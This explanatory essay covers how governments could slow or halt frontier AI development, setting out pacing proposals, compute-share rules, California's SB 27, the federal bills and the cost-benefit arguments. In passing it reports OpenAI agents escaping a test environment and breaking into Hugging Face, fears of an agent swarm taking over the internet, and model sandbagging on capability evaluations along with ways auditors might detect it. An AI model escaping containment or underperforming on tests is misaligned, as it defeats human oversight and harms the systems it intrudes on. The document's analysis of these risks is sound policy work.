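# Whether governments could stop or slow frontier AI development, and what would make them try

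## What governments would have to stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. About ten companies, in the United States and China, do nearly all of that work. In 2026 some people at those companies began asking governments to help slow it. In July, employees argued in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that society may need "the option to buy time". The letter had 1,224 signatures, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a law to slow development but called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". What a government could do to slow or stop frontier development depends on what that work physically involves.

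### How companies build and run a frontier model

To make a model, a company runs a very large computation in data centres full of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The computation goes through huge amounts of text, code and images, and at each step it adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model predicts the material a little better. This process is called training. Once it ends, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Running the model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

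Both stages consume compute, or processing power. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Our World in Data, which uses a database maintained by the research group Epoch AI, gives its highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The compute used to train notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. These figures are uncertain. When a company publishes nothing, Epoch's researchers infer the number from details such as the hardware and how it was used, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. About half the models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest. Lawmakers who want to set a compute threshold (a limit based on the amount of compute used in training) will therefore need companies to report their own numbers.

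Much of the dispute over government power concerns the difference in scale between training a model and running it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. Training therefore happens in large, expensive buildings, but the resulting model is easy to copy and move. The weights of the top downloadable models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023.

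Some companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and run, which Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls "open weights". A company can also release nothing and use the model internally, which has become important because AI systems now do part of the work of building AI systems. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Taken far enough, automated AI research would produce a system that designs its own successor without human help. This is called recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic says nobody has achieved it yet.

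### Who does the work

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) uses an index to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model, 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu also publish the weights of strong models. The seven largest training runs on Our World in Data's list all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic spends enough that its absence is probably due to missing figures.

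How far China trails the United States matters a great deal to the argument. The estimates cited here measure different things, but none is much more than a year. Raschka's three months covers only publicly released models, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, puts the American lead at four to eight months in raw capability. The group thinks China would need about a year to close the gap if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from American methods and from distillation (training one model on another's answers). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

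### Five degrees of intervention

"Stopping AI" can refer to at least five different acts, and people who oppose one sometimes favour another. The mildest is to delay or block a release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to postpone the full rollout of its GPT-5.6 model in 2026 and split it into restricted tiers after US officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had already led to restrictions on Anthropic. Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would turn such interventions into a licensing system by requiring approval before any advanced model is released, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Amodei has compared the idea to aircraft certification. Unlike grounding an aircraft, though, blocking a release leaves the company free to continue training internally and to use the blocked model to build the next one.

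A government could instead limit how fast companies improve their models. This is the core of what people now call pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development without necessarily stopping it. The only example so far is voluntary. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build successors, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the AI Futures Project suggests about nine months. As an alternative, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to devote perhaps 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

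If governments only limited the pace of AI development, models would still get stronger, but later, and human researchers could keep working with older tools in the meantime. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers this approach hopeless. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop.

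A halt would ban training more capable models, either for a fixed period or until someone meets a condition. No government is known to have ordered one. OpenAI paused its own training in July 2026 after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the pause, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The AI Futures Project thinks the simplest enforceable version of a halt would be a rule that companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Existing models would keep running and earning money, people could keep looking for more efficient methods, and companies could stockpile training data for when the ban lifted.

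Switching off models already in use is harsher, because people depend on them. The US government came close to doing this in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Anthropic kept the weights and later restored access. Such an order can shut off only models that run on a company's own servers, and unless it also covers training, the company can still work on a successor.

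Finally, governments would have to recall models that other people have already copied. No government has managed this, so the example here is hypothetical. If Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, a government that wanted to recall the model would have to find every copy, including those in countries with no reason to help. A ban on open weights would be easier, but it would only prevent further lawful copying, and Washington debated a ban during the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Barnett points out that even a developer who sincerely deletes its own model cannot prove it has done so, since ordinary training scatters copies across many chips and saved checkpoints. Even if a perfect recall were possible, it would leave the chips and the knowledge needed to train the model again.

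The more severe measures are not always harder to carry out. A government can suspend a model that one company runs on its own servers with a single instruction to that company, but to slow the company's research it needs auditors with enough inside access to tell what the company's chips are doing. That may be why the United States has already used the fourth of these measures but not the second or third.

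### Can, would and should

Arguments about stopping AI tend to use evidence about one of three questions to answer another. Whether a government can stop it depends on legal powers and physical means. Whether a government would try depends on what its leaders want, what they fear and who pressures them. Whether it should try depends on how dangerous frontier AI is and how much good it would do.

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He was predicting what Beijing would do and judging that losing the lead would be worse than anything a pause could prevent, not assessing whether the US had the power or means to pause. Amodei's phrase "infeasible and undesirable" has a similar problem. He argues that authoritarian states must not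 get there first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Only the first reason bears on feasibility, and only if rivals would carry on, while the other two are reasons not to want a stop.

A government's willingness to slow AI development can change quickly. In mid-September, Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reported that the president rejected the idea, Congress was divided, and major legislation was unlikely before a major incident. By early December, eleven weeks later, Hashim and colleagues report, the White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and Congress had three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models. None of this amounts to a slowdown, and none of the bills has become law.

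Barnett worries that governments are becoming less able to stop or slow frontier AI development. As chips spread and training methods improve, governments lose options they have today, possibly before they want to use them. He also doubts that anyone will recognise the point at which it becomes too late to act.

People who agree on whether governments could stop or slow frontier AI development, and on whether they would, still disagree about whether they should. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that some critics expect a slowdown to entrench the leading companies just as smaller ones are catching up. Such drawbacks matter to the first two questions mainly because a government that expects them is less likely to act, or to persist.

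### One state or several, months or years

The AI Futures Project says the US government could today require American companies to pace their work, "with essentially no further preparation". The signatories of the July letter wrote that the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Both can be right, because the first claim is about one country's companies and the second is about the whole frontier. To give orders to companies on its own territory, a government needs legal authority and some inspectors. To slow the whole frontier, it needs at least one other government to do the same, and each must be able to verify that the other is keeping to the agreement.

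A country that acts alone can gain only as much time as its lead over its rivals. The AI Futures Project puts that at about a year at most, assuming China does not choose to regulate on its own, and thinks an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. Barnett similarly argues that a state that restrains itself for long risks falling behind, so almost any lasting restraint would require states to inspect each other. The United States and China are both the main developers and the dominant powers, so he thinks an agreement could start with them and each could then bring in its allies.

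What a halt has to accomplish depends on its length. In 2023 thousands of people signed a letter asking companies to pause for six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that when researchers and activists later debated the subject, the organisers could not find anyone to defend a six-month pause. Most participants thought companies already needed more than six months to prepare for their next big model. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so progress might resume with a jump. Some participants preferred to save a short halt until just before dangerous systems arrived, and to make it slightly shorter than the lead over rivals. That is sensible if someone can identify the right moment and measure the lead.

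Algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that need less compute for the same ability, would make a halt harder to sustain for years. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, training it in the same length of time two years from now would take about 11,000 chips at the low estimate and about 28 at the high one. The range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but even at the low estimate, a fixed compute threshold would within a few years allow models it was meant to prevent. Barnett concludes that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably have to restrict some AI research as well as chips.

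### Where the two sides part

One side holds that governments could slow frontier AI now. The companies are few, their data centres are large, a handful of suppliers make the chips, and Washington has already taken models offline; what is missing is the will, and events could supply it. The other side holds that a slowdown would fail or cost too much, because software leaks, rivals carry on and better methods wear away any limit, while the country that stops gives up its lead and the benefits. They disagree on five points:

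- whether existing law lets a government do more than interrupt a release or suspend a service for a few weeks;
- whether the ease of copying weights defeats control, or only makes it urgent to act before training;
- how long control of chips and data centres can hold as hardware spreads and methods improve;
- whether rival states, above all the United States and China, would stop together or exploit each other's restraint;
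- whether a crisis would push governments into lasting limits, or into a brief reaction that fades.

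## The case that governments could slow AI development now

People who think governments could slow frontier AI today point to how few companies develop it. A handful of American firms train most of the strongest models, and US officials can issue orders to any of them, inspect them or fine them. If those firms slowed down, most frontier development would slow too. A bill introduced in California in December is aimed at just five labs, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

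The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could act with almost no preparation. Its claim is mainly about practicalities, and it concedes that some of its proposals might need an act of Congress. An agency with the power to compel audits might need one too. The group thinks that within one country, auditors working inside the companies and a government willing to punish cheating would be enough, without waiting for new monitoring technology.

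### Why companies ask for orders

Several of the companies that would have to obey such an order have said they might need one. The usual explanation is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios used in July to describe the labs' position. Suppose two companies both believe a slower pace would be safer. If only one slows, it loses customers and staff, and the danger hardly falls because its rival builds the risky model anyway. If the rival slows, the company that carries on wins the market. Each therefore does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, and they end up in a race neither wanted. A rule that binds both removes the incentive to carry on, as long as each believes the government would catch the other cheating.

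Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run by six weeks gives an idea of how much a company loses by slowing down alone. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend). He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). A delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). A leading company can give up six weeks, but a year's delay would probably hand the lead to someone else.

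The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July wanted Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that a slowdown would need, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not ask anyone to start slowing down, so their request was more limited than some of the coverage implied. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026), including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

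In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Dean Ball, another signatory, as saying that most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Ball evidently expects AI to speed up a great deal and wants to limit how much. OpenAI as a company took a similar position. In a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz, it said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and offered to help the US government develop the means to do so.

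On 12 September, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm with similar motives and greater abilities could take over much of the internet.

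He also explained that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive or plan well enough for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. Today's models can, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them, before they reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators employee-level access, as banks do with some of their supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had backed the call, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

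Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, which is an obstacle to the companies agreeing on a slowdown themselves. Amodei acknowledged in the essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Six days after he published it, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Whatever its merits, the suit gives the companies another reason to prefer a law, because obeying a statute is not a deal between competitors.

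Some people who want a slowdown distrust the executives who ask for one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial rivalry makes the risks worse. But he doubts that the industry should police itself, and he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to change the pace. Four days after Amodei's essay, Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen others made a similar point in a letter to the leaders of the Senate (ARI, 2026). They asked that the government, not the companies, set binding standards, with compulsory independent audits. The collective-action argument supports them, because companies that cannot trust one another to slow down voluntarily have little reason to trust rules that each of them interprets for itself.

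### What an order could contain

In August the AI Futures Project described four kinds of order that governments could give to slow AI development. It proposed starting with the one that needs the least preparation and moving towards those that are more effective if officials carry them out well.

The quickest option is the rule that companies use their compute only to serve customers, leaving idle any chips that customers don't need. Auditors would check that the chips a company lists as serving customers are doing so. The group thinks interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers might suffice if the penalties were harsh enough.

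A company could evade the rule by having a friendly customer do part of its research. The customer would use the model to produce training data, perhaps by having it attempt thousands of problems and keeping the graded attempts, and send the data back to the company. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on what their customers do. The rule would stop frontier training altogether, but companies could still stockpile data and look for efficiency gains. The group regards the rule as a stopgap.

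Under a system of compute shares (at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research), companies could resume some training with the remaining 5%. This would be harder to audit, because much research serves both safety and capability, and a company knows far better than any official which one it is pursuing. The group proposes making companies publish the code and results of whatever they run on the safety share, with a few exceptions for secrets such as a model's design. A company that used this share to make its models stronger would then be paying for research that its competitors could also use.

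Publication may also lead companies to keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less informative about the models that matter. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, see what companies did with it, and raise it later.

The government would also measure how capable the models were and tighten the shares if progress was too fast. That would give companies a motive to make their models underperform on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The group thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model a little on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. In its projections, the group assumes that some of the safety work would also improve capabilities, as if companies were spending about 10% of their compute on capabilities instead of 5%. Most of the time gained would come while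 models were still fairly weak. The group would prefer to gain it later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable models could help with safety research.

Governments could set a minimum age for the models that companies use in AI research. Companies could train new models and sell them at once, but would have to wait about nine months before using them to help build the next ones. The rule would cause little delay while AI contributes modestly to research, and much more once AI does most of the work. Someone who doubts that AI will ever speed up its own development much can accept the rule, since they would expect it to cause little delay. The public would also get each model before the company's own AI researchers could use it, whereas companies now use models internally before release.

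Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. If the rule made exceptions for safety work and testing, companies could label other work as safety work or testing. They could also train small new models that were better than the old ones they were allowed to use, a loophole already found in California's bill.

The last option is to cap risk directly. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would each estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to catastrophe, and the government would act on a weighted average. Companies that found safer methods could go faster, and those that caught a model misbehaving would have reason to withdraw it and fix the problem. The AI Futures Project considers this the best system in principle and the hardest to run. Companies would press the assessors for lower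 estimates, and a hostile government could press for higher ones to punish a firm it disliked. Because the estimates are judgments, they leave much more room for bias than a count of chips does, and the bias would be hard to prove.

### What a 1% monthly limit means

The group illustrates the risk ceiling with a hypothetical example. At full speed, companies take a year and a half to get from AI that can do all programming to AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually every mental task. Assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time at 75%. With the ceiling, the United States could lower the risk to about 40% and still stay ahead of China. With three companies at the frontier, the group concludes that each could be allowed to run an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

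The figure follows if every month at every company is a separate gamble with the same odds. Three companies over 18 months make 54 such gambles. For the total risk to be 40%, the chance of surviving all of them must be 60%:

(1 − *r*)⁵⁴ = 0.6, so *r* ≈ 0.94% a month.

At full speed, with a 25% chance of survival, the same equation gives a monthly risk of about 2.5%. Each company would have to cut its risk by a little over 60%.

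The calculation assumes that the companies work at full speed, but the policy is meant to slow them down. If they took 30 months, there would be 90 gambles, and a 1% limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the limit would have to be about 0.57%. A regulator would do better to set the total first and divide it by the time the companies expect to take, because a constant monthly limit allows more total risk the longer they take. The group expects the risk to be lower early on, and would set the maximum for any one month above the average.

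Even 1% is very high by the standards of other industries. The group itself compares it with the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit on the chance of a catastrophic failure in an aircraft, which is one in a billion per flight hour. Spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that limit, for an outcome that could include human extinction. Yet the group thinks companies might struggle to get down to 1%. Someone who accepts its estimates could reasonably conclude that the work should stop.

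### From options to bills

By early December, lawmakers had turned several of these ideas into bills. Amodei published his outline for a federal law on 30 November, and Hashim and colleagues compared the three main bills in Congress on 4 December. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. None of the five proposals below is in force.

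| Proposal | Who would check the companies | What the authorities could block | Direct limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the companies | Training and release | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |
| California's SB 27 | Independent verifiers, from October 2028 | Progress beyond limits set by the state's emergency services office | A cap on research compute and a wait before new models can do research |
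| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Release of unacceptably dangerous models | Limits on growth in capabilities or in what goes into building models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Any release without approval | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models | None |

Amodei's wait is a short version of the AI Futures Project's age limit. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The law would also require a risk assessment whenever a company began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would stop work on models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. Companies would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had complied with the regulations, according to Mowshowitz (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,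 2026).

The wait would probably delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by much less than Amodei says he wants. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would delay it by 37. The delay is limited because a company's researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse, during the wait. The estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's speculative model of how AI might speed up its own development, but this reason does not. The shorter period Amodei had in mind was a year, about three times the 126-day estimate. To gain a year, the law would need a much longer wait, or he would have to rely on the power to block training.

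#### California's compute cap

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would cap research compute and impose a waiting period. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December with the support of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out the details in *Analyzing SB 27*. They belong to the AI Futures Project and have advised one of the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral, but they have also made the most specific criticisms of the bill.

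The bill covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. From 1 April 2027 these companies could use no more than a certain percentage of their compute for frontier research. For a certain period after finishing a model, they could test it, sell it and use it for safety work, but not use it to develop better models. The percentage and the length of that period are still blank in the draft, and the bill's effect depends largely on them. From July the emergency services office could impose other limits on the rate of progress, or require a minimum share of compute to go to safety.

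Lifland and colleagues worry most about the threshold of 10²⁵ training FLOP, below which the wait and the cap would not apply. They think a company could do its research with new models below the threshold, and that these are probably already better than the older, larger models that the wait would leave available. That may not be true yet, since the largest known training run, for GPT-6 Astra, used an estimated 94 times as much compute as the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year, the range Barnett cites, a model below the threshold would match Astra in about one to four years, or possibly sooner if it learned from the answers of larger models. The exemption would therefore cover more capable models every year, and Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising it.

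Enforcement is another weak point. Companies would report each month how they divide their compute between safety, research and customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act to cap frontier AI compute*. But the regulator would have no power to audit them until independent verification begins in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Companies could choose how to count their operations and which chips to assign to research, and start-ups could do research with a large company's newest model and pass on what they learned. The fine would be $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Since $1 million is about 1% of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure each day, the deterrent depends on the percentage, which the drafters have also left blank.

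Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill anyway. A year ago he would have opposed the risk of officials applying such a law badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks the danger is close enough to justify that risk. Congress could also block state laws. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years and could conflict with some of California's proposals, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*.

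#### The bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three federal bills. Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, are behind the bill, which is still a discussion draft. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the bill could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

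Adam Schiff's licensing bill, the MONITOR Act, would give the government more control over releases, though requiring a licence to release would not by itself slow work inside the company. The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the bills. Its original version, introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan's revised version still has no binding federal safety standards.

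SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt work, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, which would be remarkably fast, those measures would begin in July 2028. Lifland and colleagues think it more likely than not that AI will surpass human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, the emergency power would be the only part of the bill in effect when it mattered most, and officials would lack the evaluators and standards meant to help them decide when to use it.

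### Where supporters differ

Supporters disagree about whether one country should start alone. The AI Futures Project considers an international agreement far better, but it would begin by slowing American companies, partly because slower American progress would give Chinese companies less to copy or steal. If China threatened to take the lead, the United States could speed up again. In the meantime, American officials would learn how to audit companies, and companies could improve their security, which the group thinks is too weak to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their best models. How China would respond is a large uncertainty in this argument.

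Other people want a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that California lawmakers introduced a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI on the same day as SB 27. Häggström would stop development too. A halt would be easier to verify than milder measures, because an auditor can tell whether a company is training a frontier model more easily than whether it is using 5% or 15% of its compute for research.

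OpenAI and many of the employees who signed the July letter want a way to slow AI development ready in case it becomes dangerously fast. This approach fits their uncertainty about when the danger will come and requires the least of companies now. But someone would have to recognise when to slow down, get others to agree and act in time. The AI Futures Project warns that a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether AI has reached one milestone when AI passes a more dangerous one.

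The group's members are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can do all of a company's programming, which in August they expected to happen between 2027 and 2030. Some think it would clearly be good to start now, while others think this would help little or not at all, because an early slowdown might use up some of the American lead before the extra time is most valuable. They agree that the government and the companies could start with a trial, in which companies would have to use between 5% and 20% of their compute for published safety research, to find out how well auditors can enforce this before anything depends on them.

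## The case that a slowdown would fail or cost too much

The best-known opponents of a slowdown expect it to do more harm than good, though they rarely deny that Washington could order one. The most influential is David Sacks, who was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In July China's Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in blind coding tests. Sacks warned that bans on new data centres and federal approval of new models could make the United States lose its lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). In September he said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", as CBS News reported in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

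Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants companies to develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*), though he does not think speed should mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). He puts the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, although weeks earlier he said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

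The stronger arguments against a slowdown do not depend on believing that AI poses no risk, though anyone who believes that has no safety reason to accept a delay. Astral Codex Ten reports that everyone in the 2023 debate about a pause thought AI was dangerous, and several still opposed a pause.

### What a year of delay costs

The first argument is that advanced AI will speed up medicine and economic growth, so a one-year slowdown would delay those gains by about a year. Some people who would have benefited would die in the meantime. A slowdown is therefore worthwhile only if it removes enough danger to make up for those deaths.

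Amodei accepts the first premise but still wants a slowdown. He wrote in his September essay that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026; not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) estimates that nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die during a ten-year delay, about an eighth of the people now alive. If only the lives of people now alive count, each year of delay has to lower the risk of extinction by a little over one percentage point to be worthwhile. Barnett would gladly accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk by ten points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one.

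On this arithmetic, the length of delay worth accepting depends almost entirely on how dangerous people think AI is. In the AI Futures Project's hypothetical example, a ceiling on risk lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. If a takeover meant extinction, that reduction would justify a delay of nearly three decades. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1% should reject even a one-year delay. Matthew Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it, because cars, aircraft and anaesthesia became safer through wide use rather than long study beforehand. One reader, titotal, replied that people find it harder to adapt to very rapid technological change. Learning from use also requires that people survive the first serious failure.

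The estimate of a billion lives probably overstates the harm of a short delay. Matthew Barnett himself points out that medical progress depends on much more than research, and gives the example of MRI scanners, which hospitals could not have had until other industries learned to liquefy helium on a large scale. If clinical trials and factories limit how fast new treatments arrive, a year's delay in AI would delay cures by less than a year. Doctors and scientists could also keep using existing models during the delay.

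The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further than Barnett. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises average life expectancy compared with never having it, even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97%. To break even at those odds, survivors would have to live about 33 times as long as they otherwise would. But that comparison has little bearing on a delay of a year or two. Bostrom's more detailed models allow for progress in safety, and under many settings the best policy in them is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

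Bostrom's calculation covers only the interests of people now alive. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström considers those interests too and calls the case for acceleration abhorrent. He is 58 and thinks the race towards superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65.

A similar argument is that a slowdown would forgo economic growth. In a model from the research institute RAND covering 2025 to 2045, the economy grows 3.8 percentage points faster each year if society embraces AI agents than if it limits AI to specialised tools. If growth under those limits were 2% a year, the economy with agents would be about twice as large after 20 years as the economy without them. Missing one year of the faster growth would leave the economy about 3.6% smaller afterwards than it would otherwise have been. RAND presents the two scenarios as stylised, not as predictions.

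An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, because AI may soon drive most economic growth. One commenter expected growth to rise above 5% a year even if AI stopped improving in 2027, as companies put existing models into robots and other machines. The author doubted this and noted that many pause proposals would limit the supply of chips, which robot makers also need. A ban on new frontier models would therefore cost less than a limit on all AI chips.

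### Who gains from the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Sacks accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, when he attacked its co-founder Jack Clark. Sacks repeated the charge when Amodei published his outline for a law. He argued that big labs can absorb the costs of complying because those costs are fixed, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses now use, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

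Suppose audits and evaluators cost every company $50 million a year. That would be roughly 0.1% of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure at its recent rate, but half of a start-up's $100 million budget. The start-up might give up or sell itself, leaving the largest companies with less competition.

Lawmakers can avoid much of the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small companies. California's SB 27, for example, would cover only developers with very large research budgets. But small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards, so the more companies a law exempts, the more of the dangerous work it may miss.

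The effect on competition also depends on the measure. An approval process raises the cost of entering the market. A rule that slows only the leading companies helps their rivals catch up, which is why Anthropic's six-week delay was a sacrifice. A ban on all large training runs would protect the leaders most, because nobody could train a model to overtake them.

Much of the debate is about whether Anthropic is sincere. Albergotti, a technology journalist, concluded that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. Karpf notes that the company boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. Both can be right, but that doesn't tell us who would benefit, since a sincere company can still propose rules that favour it.

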